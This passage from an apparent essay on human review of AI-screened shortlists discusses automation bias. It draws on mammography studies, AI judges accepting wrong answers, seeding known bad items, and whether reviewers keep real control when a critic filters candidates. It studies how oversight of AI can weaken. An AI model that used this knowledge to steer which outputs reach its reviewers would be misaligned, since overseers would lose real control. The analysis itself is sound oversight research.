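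In the running example, screening raises the share of good candidates from 2% to 14%. Reviewers should then overlook fewer good candidates, but they may also accept bad ones more readily. If almost everything on the shortlist is good, as with the software flaws that Anthropic's reviewers confirm 94% of the time, reviewers are looking for the rare bad candidate and may get used to agreeing.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) makes it possible to separate the effect of a pool with more cancers from the effect of a visible score. Radiologists read 758 mammograms from ordinary screening, half of them from women with cancer, on two occasions six weeks apart. They saw an AI score only in the second reading.

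| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 2% |
| Half with cancer, no AI score | 81% | 33% |
| Half with cancer, AI score shown | 75% | 14% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that radiologists flag possible cancer more readily when cancer is common. But the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3 on a standard measure (the sum of the z-scores for sensitivity and specificity). A change in readiness alone wouldn't cause that. Different radiologists did the original screening, and they could consult the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms, which may explain some of the drop.

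The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because the same radiologists produced both. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, and seeing its score made the radiologists more cautious about recalling women, closer to how they would read in that setting. They recalled far fewer healthy women and were better overall at telling the groups apart (about 1.75 on the same measure). They also missed 39 cancers they had caught without the score, and caught 16 they had missed without it.

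Combining selection with visible scores can be harmless in real screening programmes. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies of programmes in which AI sorted women by risk before people read their mammograms. The programmes found as many cancers as before (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07) and recalled 11% fewer women. Each study had set its threshold to keep detection at its previous level, so the result shows what careful tuning can achieve.

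### Designing the review

Hiding the critic's score removes the most direct cause of automation bias, which is why Zheng and colleagues withheld scores from their reviewers. But the score can also give reviewers useful information. Al-Bazzaz's radiologists needed 13 seconds per examination with it and 21 without. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a compromise used in a British programme, where radiologists decided without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, senior colleagues reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible. A screening team could likewise collect reviewers' verdicts first and show the critic's reasons only where its verdict differs from theirs.

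Zhou's results support asking for a verdict first, though they come only from AI judges. A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted 1.2%. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and on programming tasks it slightly increased the weakest judge's overestimate. Someone reviewing a proof of an open problem usually can't solve the problem independently, but could write down beforehand what a valid proof would have to establish.

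The reviewer should commit to a decision as well as a description. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI in 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly. A written record also matters because people can lose track of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses the term "choice blindness" for annotators' failure to notice that someone has swapped their stated preference.

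*Seeding* means slipping known bad items into the review to keep people alert. The evidence that it does so is weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen everything.

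Seeding is more useful for measurement. If the seeds are bad candidates that the critic passed, the fraction that reviewers accept shows how often they make the same mistakes as the critic. Fifty seeds give only a rough estimate, since an acceptance rate of 37% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%.

Mixing random rejects into the shortlist stops reviewers from assuming that everything they see has passed, and their verdicts on those rejects also serve as an audit sample. The argument that this affects vigilance is based on the findings about rare targets. Adding 100 rejects to the 114 passed candidates would lower the share of good candidates from 14% to about 8%, but nearly double the reviewers' work.

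Showing reviewers the critic's reasons can also backfire. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias, and that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. A criticism that points to a specific fault at least gives the reviewer something to check, though how much that helps depends on how easy the check is. Sossavi's second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. Khan and colleagues' results support showing the best case for each side, so that the reviewer sees an objection to every argument.

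### Whether people still decide

Supporters of screening can argue that people keep the final decision, because no candidate succeeds without their approval. Reviewers can reject the whole shortlist and, with suitable tools, reorder it. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's rules into questions for developers, including whether overseers can adjust a ranking. Supporters can also point out that reviewers with time for only 114 of 1,000 candidates would leave 886 unread with or without a critic.

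The opposing view is that the critic's selection of candidates matters more than the reviewers' choice among them. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and appointing competent reviewers isn't enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Reviewers may meet all four for the shortlisted candidates, but for the rejected ones they lack the relevant knowledge and usually the power to intervene. They could then be blamed for outcomes they had little chance to prevent, a position that *Flow-by-Flow* describes with Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

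It matters why the 886 candidates went unread, so supporters can't settle the argument by pointing to them. A critic can exclude the same kind of candidate every round, whereas reading at random gives every kind a chance each time. This is especially serious when the candidates are job applicants, who each have a claim to fair consideration.

Reviewers have a stronger claim to be in charge if they choose the reference judgement, set the cutoff, read a sample of the rejects and can have the critic changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states a similar requirement, that a system should respond to people's reasons and that someone who understood it and could influence it should be answerable for what it does. Less is known about how people use such powers at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments have used artificial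 checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.
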